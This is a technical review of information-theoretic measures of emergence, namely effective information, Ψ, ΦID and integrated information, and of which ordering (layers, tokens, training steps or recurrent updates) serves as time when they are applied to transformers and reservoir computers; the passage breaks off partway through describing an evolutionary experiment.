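# What counts as time when measures of emergence are applied to neural networks

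## What the measures of emergence ask of time

Emergence occurs when a whole behaves in ways that its parts, examined one at a time, do not explain. For example, a flock of birds turns together although no single bird directs it. Mostly philosophers discussed the idea until recent decades, when several research groups tried to measure emergence using information theory, the mathematics of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The measures treated here all take a system's state at one moment and its state at a later moment, and test whether a description of the whole links the two better than a description of the parts.

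"Later" has an obvious meaning for a flock, but it has several for artificial neural networks, to which researchers now apply the same measures. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, to turn an input into an output. The computation passes through a stack of layers, one after another. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and runs the stack again for each. Before any of this, training changes the weights over many small steps. Recurrent networks also update their state by feeding it back into themselves. Each of these orderings can supply an earlier and a later state, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, count the timescale among the choices that the researcher has to make and defend. In this report, a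 measure's time axis is the ordering from which it takes its two states.

### Bits, synergy and redundancy

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. In general, the uncertainty of a quantity whose values have probabilities p is its entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p) bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing X lowers the uncertainty about Y. Suppose a clerk records the result X of a fair coin toss as Y and makes an error one time in ten. Knowing X lowers the uncertainty about Y from one bit to 0.47 bits, the entropy of a quantity with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so I(X;Y) is 0.53 bits.

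When two sources carry information about a target, that information can be divided according to which source holds it. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) uses a pair of eyes as an example. A person who closes one eye still sees the colours of a scene, because both eyes supply them, but loses the stereoscopic sense of depth, which depends on comparing the two images. The colour information is redundant and the depth information is synergistic. If X₁ and X₂ are both copies of a fair coin Y, each alone gives the full bit about Y and the pair gives no more, so there is one bit of redundancy. If X₁ and X₂ are instead independent fair coins and Y records whether they match, neither alone gives any information about Y but together they determine it, so there is one bit of synergy.

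In 2010 Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundant, unique to the first source, unique to the second, and synergistic. The data determine only three quantities, which are the information each source carries alone and the information the pair carries together. Solving for the four parts therefore requires a definition of redundancy from outside the data.

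### Effective information

Erik Hoel and co-authors published the first of the three measures in 2013; Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, retells and revises it. The theory treats a system as a Markov chain, a list of states with a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each possible next one. Set the system to every state equally often, let it take one step, and compute the mutual information between the state you set and the state that follows. The result is the effective information, EI. For N states, with p(j|i) the probability that state j follows state i, the formula is

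EI = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ p(j|i) log₂ [ N · p(j|i) / Σₖ p(j|k) ]

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defends the equal weights on the ground that they make EI depend only on the transition table, not on the data the system happens to receive. If the table is known, the "setting" can be done on paper, without touching the system.

The survey's example has four states. From any of the first three, the chain moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. From the fourth, it never leaves. If each starting state has a weight of 1/4, all four are equally likely again after one step, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Once the starting state is known, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth, or 1.19 bits on average. EI is the difference, 0.81 bits.

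Merging the first three states into one gives a chain of two states, each of which is always followed by itself, and raises the EI to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a rise from the fine description to the coarse one causal emergence. Here the rise is 0.19 bits, and Hoel explains that merging removes noise because the random shuffling inside the group no longer counts.

The arithmetic also allows a more sober reading, because the whole gain in this chain comes from setting the fourth state more often. At both levels, the present state predicts only which group the next state will be in. Equal weights on the four states give the two groups odds of 3 to 1, for an entropy of 0.81 bits, while equal weights on the two merged states give even odds, for an entropy of 1 bit. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the coarse description could never come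 out ahead if both levels used the same ensemble (the set of cases over which one takes the probabilities), because processing data cannot add information.

In one of its two forms, Hoel's 2026 version divides EI by log₂ N, the largest value EI can reach. The ratio equals determinism (how narrowly each state fixes its successor) minus degeneracy (how far different states lead to the same successors), and for the four-state chain it rises from 0.41 to 1. Hoel supports the change with a chain of eight states in two closed blocks of four. Merging each block into one state leaves EI at 1 bit but raises the ratio from 1/3 to 1. One can object that the information hasn't changed and only the divisor has shrunk. Hoel points out that gains in the ratio can appear even with observed frequencies at both levels. The dispute matters little for the question of time, since both versions are computed from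 the same table of one-step transitions.

### Ψ: the whole against the sum of its parts

Rosas and colleagues start from parts instead of states. Their system has micro-units X₁ to Xₙ and a macrovariable V, which is any quantity that one can compute from the present state of the micro-units, such as their average. V is emergent in their sense if it predicts the future beyond what the single parts predict. The quick test is the quantity Ψ (psi):

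Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [ I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later) ]

A value above zero suffices for emergence, whatever definition of redundancy one prefers.

The smallest example is a two-bit version of the first example in *Reconciling emergences*. Both bits start as fair coin flips, and their parity records whether they match. At each step the system draws a new pair at random, keeping the same parity with probability 0.9 and switching it otherwise. If V is the parity, then like the clerk's ledger it carries 0.53 bits about its own next value. Either bit alone gives no information about the present parity, and so none about the next one. The sum in brackets is therefore zero, and Ψ is 0.53 bits. Neither bit alone predicts the next value of either bit, so the only information that carries over from one step to the next is about their parity.

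Hoel's original measure gives a different result for the same system. EI is 0.53 bits when the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 are treated as the states of a chain, and it is still 0.53 bits when they are merged by parity, so there is no causal emergence in the 2013 sense. Because the two theories use the term "causal emergence" for different quantities, a report of it in a neural network means little without the name of the measure used.

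Ψ also depends on what counts as a part. If we describe the same system by two other bits, the parity and the first bit, the parity becomes a part that predicts itself, and Ψ falls to zero even though nothing physical has changed. Mediano and colleagues accept this in their 2021 review and argue that the results of a theory of wholes and parts should change when the parts do. That defence is reasonable for a flock, where the parts are clearly the birds. In a network, the parts could be neurons, attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) or whole layers, and the defence doesn't establish which to use.

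A negative Ψ is inconclusive, as a small extension of the example shows. Suppose each of the two parts has a second bit, which is the same in both parts and stays fixed throughout a run. Across many runs, this shared bit is 0 in half and 1 in the other half. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V carries 1.53 bits about its own future, and each part alone carries 1 bit about V's future, the shared one, so Ψ is 1.53 − 2 = −0.47. Yet the parity persists as it did before. Ψ is negative because the formula subtracts the shared bit twice, although V contains it only once. With n parts, the formula subtracts anything common to all of them n times, which in a large system with much redundancy can outweigh any amount of synergy.

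In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add the excess back. Their simplest correction adds (n − 1) times the redundancy that all parts share, which restores the 0.53 bits in the example. They tested it on ten simulated birds, with the flock's centre of mass as V and one simulation step between the two moments. For the tightest flock, in which the birds circle together, Ψ averaged −1.39 before the correction and 0.66 after it. For schools of ten real fish, Ψ rose from −0.01 to 0.98.

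The correction makes Ψ depend on a definition of redundancy. Sas and colleagues use minimum mutual information (MMI), which equates redundancy with the information that the least informative single source provides. Suppose two unrelated coins lie on a table and keep their faces, and V is the pair. Ψ is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be. MMI finds one bit of redundancy because each coin reveals one bit about the pair, even though the bits are different. This raises the corrected Ψ to 1 bit. With ten parts, the correction adds nine times the redundancy, so any overestimate of the redundancy is also multiplied by nine. A positive corrected value is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than a positive Ψ.

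The test also requires that V be readable from the present state of the parts, possibly with some noise, a condition that Rosas and colleagues call supervenience. Without it, the test is trivial to pass. For example, a temperature record from another city would have a high Ψ because it predicts its own future and is unrelated to the network's neurons. The condition also rules out most quantities computed from several moments at once, such as the spectrum of a signal.

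### ΦID: sixteen ways to carry information forward

Unlike Ψ, integrated information decomposition (ΦID) doesn't need a macrovariable chosen in advance. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) starts with the time-delayed mutual information I(X₁, X₂ now; X₁, X₂ later), which is all the information the present pair gives about the later pair. It then divides this information according to how the two parts hold it at each of the two times. PID gives four possibilities at each time, so there are sixteen terms, which the paper groups into six kinds.

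| Held before ↓ / held after → | by both parts | by part 1 only | by part 2 only | only by the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by both parts | storage (persistent redundancy) | erasure | erasure | upward causation |
| by part 1 only | copy | storage | transfer | upward causation |
| by part 2 only | copy | transfer | storage | upward causation |
| only by the two together | downward causation | downward causation | downward causation | storage (persistent synergy) |

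The two corners of the table that matter most for the work on neural networks are persistent redundancy and persistent synergy. Persistent redundancy is information that each part holds on its own at both the earlier and the later moment, as when two neurons share the same value and keep it. Persistent synergy is information that the pair holds at both moments but no single part holds at either. All 0.53 bits in the parity example are persistent synergy. Rosas and colleagues call persistent synergy "causal decoupling" because a collective property persists without any individual part influencing it or being influenced by it.

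ΦID can distinguish systems that get the same score on an older measure. Mediano and colleagues compare three systems of two bits. In the first, one bit passes its value to the other. In the second, the parity of the pair determines the next value of one bit. In the third, the parity stays the same at every step. The older measure takes the information the whole system carries about its future and subtracts what each part carries about its own future. It gives exactly 1 bit for all three systems. ΦID assigns that bit to transfer in the first system, to downward causation in the second and to persistent synergy in the third.

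The decomposition requires a definition of redundancy, as PID does. It has sixteen unknowns. Ordinary mutual information supplies nine equations, since one can take part 1, part 2 or the pair at each of the two times. A redundancy function from PID supplies six more, for two sources against each of three targets, forwards and backwards in time. The sixteenth equation requires a further definition, of what is redundant at both times at once. Mediano and colleagues mostly use an extension of MMI, which sets this persistent redundancy to the smallest of the four mutual informations between one part now and one part later.

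The amount of persistent synergy can depend on how redundancy is defined, as the two coins that keep their faces show. We would expect two bits of storage, one in each coin. Solving the sixteen equations with the MMI definitions gives those two bits, but also 2 bits of persistent synergy, 1 bit going from redundant to synergistic, 1 bit going the other way, and four terms of −1 bit each that bring the total down to the correct 2. A function that gave zero redundancy for independent coins would give zero persistent synergy here. For any two unrelated signals, MMI gives persistent synergy equal to twice the information that the less predictable signal carries about its own future. This happens because MMI can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources, a problem Riedl and Rosas point out.

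To defend MMI, Mediano and colleagues repeated their analyses with a second function, CCS, and found that the two ranked 1,053 natural and artificial systems almost identically (a correlation of 0.95). But these rankings used the whole-minus-parts measure with persistent redundancy added back. For the two coins, that measure is correctly zero under MMI because the spurious terms cancel. The agreement is therefore reassuring about the aggregate, but much less so about persistent synergy alone.

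### Five requirements on a time axis

All three measures are calculated from pairs of states and the probability of each pair. The results mean what their names suggest only if the time axis provides the same variables at both ends, the same update rule at every step, a stated ensemble, a chosen lag, and a state complete enough that earlier states don't help predict the next one.

First, "its own future" presupposes that the later quantity is the same quantity as the earlier one. If the parity example records the earlier state as two bits but the later state as parity and first bit, the dynamics don't change, yet ΦID classifies all 0.53 bits as downward causation instead of persistent synergy. This is because the later parity is now held by a single part, rather than only by the pair. Swapping the labels of the two later parts does less harm. It turns storage in one part into transfer between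 parts, but persistent redundancy and persistent synergy keep their values.

The measures need a repeating rule because researchers often have one long recording and treat every pair of consecutive states as a fresh sample of one process. If a bit copies itself at odd steps and flips at even steps, each step is perfectly predictable and carries one bit of information, but the mutual information computed from the pooled steps is zero. Pooling can also make information appear where there is none. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time in the first half of a recording and 10% in the second, with every toss independent of the last, each toss in the pooled pairs seems to carry 0.32 bits about the next, entirely because the coin's bias changed.

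The ensemble can change a result as much as the system does. In the four-state chain, equal weights on the four states give 0.81 bits and equal weights on the merged states give 1 bit. One long recording gives zero at either level, because a run either shuffles at random among three of the states or stays in the fourth. Hoel objects to measures that take their probabilities from data, because a perfect copier scores only 0.08 bits when its input is 1 in 99% of cases. Rosas and colleagues object to equal weights, which may count transitions that the system never makes, and Mediano and colleagues accordingly use the system's long-run frequencies. Both sides are right, but Hoel is asking what the mechanism could do and the others are asking what the system does. Hoel's approach still requires someone to choose a distribution. *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation* (Comolatti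 and Hoel, 2022) states that one cannot apply measures of causation without specifying how often each possible cause occurs.

A statement of the ensemble should also specify whether someone set the earlier states or only observed them. If a hidden third bit flipped one time in ten and determined the parity of the two visible bits, recordings of the visible bits would match the parity example in every statistic, including Ψ. But setting the visible bits by hand would not affect the next parity.

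The lag is the number of steps between the two states. For the surviving parity, Ψ is 0.53 bits at a lag of one, 0.32 at two and under 0.01 at ten. Rosas and colleagues used a lag of 1,000 updates for colliding patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. For electrical recordings from a macaque's brain, they used 8 milliseconds, and Ψ stayed positive at lags of up to about 0.2 seconds. The size of one step is also a choice. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) builds large-scale elements that each span one or more small-scale updates, and searches over both spatial and temporal scales for the strongest result.

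Completeness is the hardest of the five to meet. A process is Markovian if, once the present state is known, the earlier past doesn't help predict the future. Suppose two independent fair coin flips set a bit's first two values, and each later value repeats the one from two steps before. The mutual information between consecutive values is zero, even though the last two values together fully determine the next. If the state includes both of those values, the mutual information between consecutive states is 2 bits. Mediano and colleagues acknowledge that two moments capture everything in a Markovian system but may miss important phenomena in other systems.

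The three measures do not depend on these conditions to the same degree.

| Requirement | EI | Ψ | ΦID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same variables at both ends | Not for the number itself, which any channel from inputs to outputs has; yes when one grouping of states must serve for causes and effects | Strict for V; the single parts enter only at the earlier moment | Strict: "storage" and "transfer" lose their meaning without it |
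| A rule that repeats | One application yields a value; repetition makes it a property of the system | Strict for a single recording; unnecessary if many runs supply the same step | As for Ψ |
| A stated ensemble | Strict and built in: equal weights on all states | Strict, with a free choice | Strict, with a free choice |
| A chosen lag | One application of the table unless stated otherwise | Strict | Strict |
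| A complete state | Strict: a state that leaves something out has no single transition table | Strict that V follows from the present state; otherwise the value exists but may mislead | The value exists without it but may omit part of what the past reveals |

EI is thus the easiest measure to apply to a single pass through a network, where the rule may differ at every layer, but it has the strictest requirement on states, which must form a complete list. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* extends the approach to continuous states because Hoel's original framework covers only chains that are discrete in both time and state. A network's activations, the numbers its neurons output, are continuous, so anyone measuring their EI has to choose the range over which "equally often" applies. Ψ and ΦID can be computed from any paired data, so they are easy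 to apply to almost any ordering, including orderings for which words like "persistent" have no clear meaning.

### Time axis and tracking axis

Studies of emergence usually plot their results along some ordering, which may differ from the one used to compute the measure. Sas and colleagues computed Ψ from successive steps of a flock simulation, then compared the results across settings of a parameter that controls how strongly the birds avoid each other. The simulation steps were the time axis, and the avoidance parameter was a tracking axis, an ordering used to arrange finished measurements.

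A tracking axis and a time axis respond differently to shuffling. Reordering the points along a tracking axis changes the shape of the curve but not the values on it, whereas reordering the states along a time axis changes the values, because each is computed from a pair of neighbouring states.

In neural networks, the time axis and the tracking axis are easy to confuse because the same ordering can serve as either. If a study compares the activations in one layer with those in the next, layers are its time axis. Layers are a tracking axis in a study that compares activations from one token to the next, separately within each layer, and plots the results by depth. A rise in synergy in the middle layers means something different in each study. In the token study, it means that units in those layers jointly hold information from one token to the next, but it isn't evidence that anything synergistic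 passes from layer to layer.

Researchers can save copies of a network's weights, known as checkpoints, at intervals during training and compute a measure on each one. The resulting curve shows how the measure changes over training, but each value depends on only one checkpoint. Some measures used this way don't require a time series within a checkpoint either. O-information, the net balance of redundancy over synergy among several variables, requires only the values those variables take at the same moment.

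## How influence travels across layers, tokens and training steps

Most language models, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, are decoder-only transformers, whose computation can be drawn as a grid. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) put tokens on the horizontal axis and layers on the vertical axis, so that each cell is one layer's work on one token. Training adds a third axis, because every training step changes the weights and therefore the contents of the whole grid. Influence travels along the three axes by different routes, and two cells can share information even when no route joins them.

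### Inside the grid

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following a single token through the layers. The model first converts the token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. This vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two stages. In the first, several attention heads work in parallel, each copying information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current one. In the second, a small network called a multi-layer perceptron processes the token's vector without input from any other token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token from these probabilities.

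An attention head computes a key and a value from each token's residual stream, and a query from the current token's stream. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies into its output. Later tokens never affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. Programs that generate text usually store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

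### Two routes from one token to the next

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the routes down exactly. Let h(i, ℓ) be the residual stream of token i after layer ℓ, where ℓ = 0 is the embedding (the vector that enters the first layer) and ℓ = L is the top layer. The attention route is

h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ + 1), where j is i or any later token,

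and the token route is

h(i, L) → probabilities → token i + 1 → h(i + 1, 0).

Attention always leads one layer up. Only the generated token leads down, from the top of one column to the bottom of the next.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. When a head in layer 5 adds its output to the residual stream of the tenth token, layer 5 has already computed its keys and values for that token, so they don't contain the new output. Layer 6 computes its keys and values from the updated stream, and its heads can read them at the eleventh token. The head in layer 5 can affect its own next output only if its influence passes through layers 6 to 12, changes which token the model samples, and then passes from that token's embedding through layers 1 to 4.

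| Where a head's output can have an effect | While the model reads a fixed text | While the model generates |
|---|---|---|
| Higher layers, same token | Yes, through the residual stream | Yes, through the residual stream |
| Higher layers, later tokens | Yes, through keys and values | Yes, through keys and values and through the sampled token |
| Its own layer or lower ones, later tokens | No | Only through the sampled token |
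| Any layer, earlier tokens | No | No |

The token route can carry only a little information. Tirosh and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits per token. The amount is usually smaller, because a token that was nearly certain in advance carries almost no information. When a model reads a fixed text, as in ordinary pretraining or prompt processing, the token route is absent because the next token comes from the text, whatever the top layer computed. Mozer and colleagues add that in pretraining the model processes all positions in parallel, so each layer handles the first token and the thousandth at the same time. The order of the tokens then determines what can depend on what, but not when each token is processed.

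A measure can still find information shared between one token and the next in a fixed text. Suppose half of the texts are English and half are French, and a head's output records only the language. Its output at one token gives one bit of information about its output at the next because both depend on the same earlier words. Neither output influences the other, so if an experimenter overwrote the first, the second would stay the same.

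Recordings of activations alone don't show whether earlier activations influenced later ones through the tokens the model wrote. Suppose we record every activation while a model writes a text, and again while it reads the finished text from the beginning. The two recordings are identical apart from rounding errors, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. Ψ, ΦID and any other measure computed from the recordings will have the same values for both. Telling the two cases apart requires an intervention, such as changing an attention head's output, which can change the words that follow when the model is writing but not when it is reading.

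The lack of a route from later layers back to earlier ones limits what a network can compute. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) had networks work out a walker's position on a small grid from a list of 100 moves and turns. A standard transformer reached 68% accuracy, while a version in which every layer could read the combined output of all layers at earlier tokens reached 100%. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks to combine a series of permutations of five objects. The standard transformer could handle up to six permutations and was at chance from twelve on. With the same number of training steps, a network that fed its output probabilities back at every token solved every length up to the sixteen used in training. They also cite an experiment by Biran and co-authors on questions that take two steps of reasoning.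 When a language model resolved the first step in too late a layer, routing that result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

Yet a transformer can often produce the right answer at every token without carrying a state from one token to the next. Mozer and colleagues give the parity of a string of bits as an example. The first layer can compute the parity of each pair, the second can combine those results into the parity of each group of four, and so on, so a string of n bits needs about log₂ n layers.

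A measure along the token axis can show that a value at one token predicts the value at the next, even if the network never passes that value between them. Suppose the first bit of a string is a fair coin flip and each later bit is independently 1 with probability 0.1. The running parity then keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each step, so the mutual information between successive parities is 0.53 bits. A recurrent network can carry the parity from step to step, whereas a transformer can compute each parity afresh from the text without passing any parity between tokens. The mutual information between the recorded parities is 0.53 bits in both cases.

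### Where the rule repeats

The token axis meets the requirement that a time axis have the same update rule at every step, since a transformer applies the same weights to every token. But the state that the rule acts on keeps growing, because each token adds a set of keys and values to the cache. What the model does at the next token depends on that token and the whole cache, so the previous token's residual stream isn't enough to determine it.

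Each layer has its own weights, so the step from layer 3 to layer 4 follows a different rule from the step from layer 4 to layer 5. Pooling these steps as samples of one process can cause the errors described earlier for a bit that alternately copies and flips itself. It is safer to choose one pair of layers and collect its states over many texts, which serve as the ensemble. This gives a separate value for each pair of layers.

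Training repeats a rule too. Each step takes a batch of data, calculates how the prediction error on that batch would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In its simplest form the rule is

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on the current batch.

Each training step uses new data, and the step size often follows a schedule. Activations at one training step can affect activations at a later one only through the weights and any running averages that the training method keeps. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and there are no further steps along this time axis.

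A training run is also a single history, so researchers who want an ensemble have to decide which parts of the model correspond between runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, show why this is difficult. They studied models with the GPT-2 small architecture on a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name, and searched for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from another sentence and checked whether the model's answer switched accordingly in more than 90% of cases. Five models that differed only in their random seed each needed two heads, but the pair was different in every model. Heads with the same label in different runs can therefore have different functions, and averaging over runs by label would mix those functions together.

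### Turning time into depth

Layers behave most like moments in time when they share their weights. A recurrent network applies one set of weights repeatedly to its own state. Unrolling the network copies all its neurons for each step and connects each copy to the next with those same weights. This produces a feedforward network (one without loops) whose layers are the successive moments of the original. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a recurrent network of three neurons, in a figure adapted from Rumelhart et al. (1986). Ten updates of that network become eleven rows of three neurons, because the starting state has its own row.

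Unrolling a recurrent network doesn't change any quantity that depends only on pairs of successive states. For example, a unit that copies its own value with an error one time in ten carries 0.53 bits from one update to the next in the recurrent network, and the same amount from each copy to the copy above it in the unrolled network. EI, Ψ and ΦID all keep their values if we treat the copies as a single unit at successive moments.

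A transformer can also be recurrent in depth if all its layers use the same weights, as in the Universal Transformer, which Fan and colleagues discuss. Mozer and colleagues survey many such "looped" transformers, including some methods that repeat layers of an existing model without further training. The success of those methods suggests that layers of an ordinary transformer can use one another's output to some extent, which Mozer and colleagues attribute to the residual connections. But the layers of an ordinary transformer still have different weights, so its forward pass applies a different rule at each layer.

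Looping in depth also doesn't change the routes between tokens. If each update of a state depends on the previous one and on a new token, the state must still move up the stack with every update. Some other designs add a route. State-space models, for instance, pass information from one token to the next within the same layer, so each layer has its own state along the token axis.

A plain recurrent network unrolls in only one way. Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer with added feedback can unroll in several ways, because it has three orderings: its layers, its input positions and the successive passes in which it generates output. Calling such a network "recurrent" therefore doesn't specify which ordering counts as time.

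### The dispute over integrated information

Researchers disagree about whether a transformer has any integrated information, a quantity from a theory that Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory is about consciousness, but the quantity can be treated simply as a measurement. Tononi and colleagues describe it informally as how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost under the least damaging cut. If some part can be disconnected without any loss, the value is zero.

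Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, argue that a transformer integrates nothing in this sense. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model with 64 layers. They start with a single forward pass. External input determines the first layer, and no later layer affects it, so it can't belong to an integrated system. The same argument then rules out the second layer, and each layer after it.

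Whether the elimination is appropriate depends on what the layers represent. Suppose two binary units swap their values at every update. The pair's current state gives 2 bits of information about its next state, determining it completely, but neither unit's current value gives any information about its own next value. This remains true if we unroll one update into two layers of two units and treat the layers as the same pair at two moments. If we instead treat the layers as four separate units existing at the same time, the upper two have no effect on the lower two, and integrated information is zero. Shardlow and Przybyła take the second view, following the theory's own treatment of feedforward networks. The zero therefore follows from the definition, without any measurement of LaMDA.

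He and colleagues give an exact example in which integrated information depends on how a network is wired, even though its input-output behaviour stays the same. They compare a recurrent network of four noisy parity units with a feedforward chain. After two updates, both networks give each output with the same probability for every input, but integrated information is 0.28 bits in the recurrent network and zero in the chain. They also prove that for every recurrent network, and any chosen number of steps, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour and zero integrated information. *The unfolding argument* had earlier used theorems from the theory of computation to object to theories that rest on causal structure. In He and colleagues' example, an experiment can still distinguish the two networks, because recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour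 of the right network after about 17 trials.

Other measures can be nonzero for networks without loops. The whole-minus-parts measure from the previous section is 1 bit for a pair in which one bit passes its value to the other without feedback. A variant of integrated information designed for feedforward networks uses random noise sent from one layer to the next.

The usual reply to the feedforward argument is that a language model runs more than one pass. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, says that language models have a limited form of recurrence because past outputs return as input. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* (2024) distinguishes this from the recurrence in a recurrent model, which feeds back a hidden state containing all the intermediate information of the computation so far. An autoregressive model feeds back only the tokens it has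 produced, which may lack information that the next step needs.

Shardlow and Przybyła had anticipated the reply. They say that each pass is tightly connected internally but communicates with the next only through the single word it produces, so separating the passes makes little difference. They compare this to two people who exchange words without forming one integrated system.

Their description is exact for a program without a key-value cache, which recomputes everything from the text at each pass, so only the text carries over. A program with a cache produces the same output but also carries over stored vectors from every layer. Suppose an experimenter briefly alters one attention head's output during generation. With a cache, the altered keys and values in higher layers remain and can affect all later tokens. If there is no cache, the next pass recomputes those keys and values from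 the text, and the alteration has a lasting effect only if it changed the sampled token.

The cache therefore weakens the claim that the passes exchange only a word. But it doesn't supply the kind of loop relevant to the theory, because influence through the cache moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Influence returns to the lower layers only through the sampled token, so Chalmers is right that there is a loop, and Shardlow and Przybyła are right that it is narrow. The amount of integration measured in this loop depends on the units, program and time axis the researcher chooses.

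### Integrated information with generated tokens as time

Miyanishi and Mitani (2024), in *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers*, chose the generation loop. They regard integrated information as not computable for the transformer's forward pass alone, because the theory presupposes a state that updates from its predecessor. In their estimate, t counts the generation steps, the state at t is the token that the model samples, and the lag is one. The formula is a whole-minus-parts measure:

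Φ̂ = I(tokens before t; token t) − [ I(part 1 before t; part 1 at t) + I(part 2 before t; part 2 at t) ]

The two parts come from the division that gives the smallest result. In the formula, the earlier state has become the whole text before t, which Miyanishi and Mitani justify by noting that the model appends each sampled token to its context. But the measure then compares a long text with a single token, although it requires the same variables at both ends. They also don't say what the two parts of a single token would be. The measure leaves out everything inside the grid, unlike the work on a "synergistic core", which follows attention heads from one generated token to the next.

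They trained GPT-2 Medium for one pass through WikiText, a standard text dataset, with the sum of this estimate and perplexity as the training objective. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The two were highly correlated across batches, as one would expect, because in their derivation the estimate's first term contains the log-probability used to calculate perplexity.

The estimate was negative, which Miyanishi and Mitani take to suggest that GPT-2 lacks sufficient cause-effect power, perhaps because of its limited capacity. A negative value doesn't support that conclusion, because the measure, like Ψ, subtracts shared information once for each part. Redundancy alone can therefore make it negative, and language is highly redundant. Their choice of t is also hard to justify if they trained GPT-2 in the usual way, because each next token would then have come from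 the WikiText corpus, and the feedback they based that choice on would have been absent.

Miyanishi and Mitani themselves call the quantity "superficial". One reason they give is that the state becomes part of the next input, whereas the states the theory describes remain inside the system. Another is that one can separate the transformer from the sampling procedure without disrupting either.

Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, also treat consecutive generated tokens as a transition, but they take the state from the model's internal representations. They compress each token's representation into a smaller set of numbers, set each number to 1 if it is above the mean and 0 if it is below, and count how often each pattern follows each other pattern. An answer of n tokens provides n − 1 transitions, which is very little data. One of their sample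 answers has 151 tokens and so provides 150 transitions, but even four units have 16 patterns and 256 possible transitions.

They also assume that every unit is connected to every other. On the grid, however, a layer's output at one token can affect the same layer's output at the next token only through the sampled token. The table of counts therefore shows which representations tend to follow which, but does not establish that one produces the next.

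Akbari and colleagues then used a simpler quantity from the same table, intrinsic information, as a reward in training. It is high when each pattern has a definite predecessor and a definite successor. The trained model's answers became up to 31% shorter, with accuracy close to the original. A pattern that occurs only once has only one recorded successor, so a table built from few tokens looks deterministic whatever the network is doing. This may partly explain why training shortened the answers.

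## Recurrent networks, which have a time of their own

A recurrent network updates the same neurons by the same rule at every step, so its updates form the kind of time axis the measures were designed for. Two groups have computed Ψ along this axis, both for reservoir computers. Ψ is the information a macrovariable carries about its own future minus the information each part carries about that future.

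In a reservoir computer, a signal enters a recurrent network, the reservoir, whose connections never change. A readout forms weighted sums of the neurons' values, and training adjusts only the weights in these sums. The reservoir mixes the present input with traces of earlier ones, so a simple readout is often enough to predict what the signal will do next. In one common version the reservoir's state r follows the rule

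r(t+1) = (1 − h) · r(t) + h · tanh( C·r(t) + W·u(t) + θ )

Here u is the signal, C holds the connections between neurons, W holds the input weights, θ is a constant, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The step size h sets how fast the neurons' values change. With h = 0.005, each neuron keeps 99.5% of its old value at every update.

### Evolving networks that forecast chaos

In *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) used this rule with 100 neurons connected like 100 regions of the human cortex. The task was to forecast one of six chaotic systems, each with three variables. One was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and the other five came from a collection by Sprott. After fitting the readout to predict the next value of the signal, the researchers fed the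 network 500 steps of a new series. Then they disconnected the signal and let the network run for 1,000 steps on its own predictions.

They measured Ψ over those 1,000 steps, with the forecast as the macrovariable V, the 100 neurons as the parts, and a lag of one update. They chose this lag because the readout learns to predict one step ahead and because the next state of each chaotic system depends only on its present state. This setup satisfies Ψ's assumptions better than most applications to neural networks do. The second reason for the lag also holds for the network, since the reservoir's present state completely determines the next one once the forecast replaces the signal. V also meets the supervenience condition because it is a weighted sum of the neurons' present values.

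Tolle and colleagues evolved the networks to vary their performance. They tuned five settings: the strength and density of the reservoir's connections, the strength of the input, the constant θ, and a penalty on large readout weights. Each population contained 100 networks with random settings. In each generation, the algorithm compared two networks, randomly shifted some settings of the worse one, and overwrote others with the better one's values.

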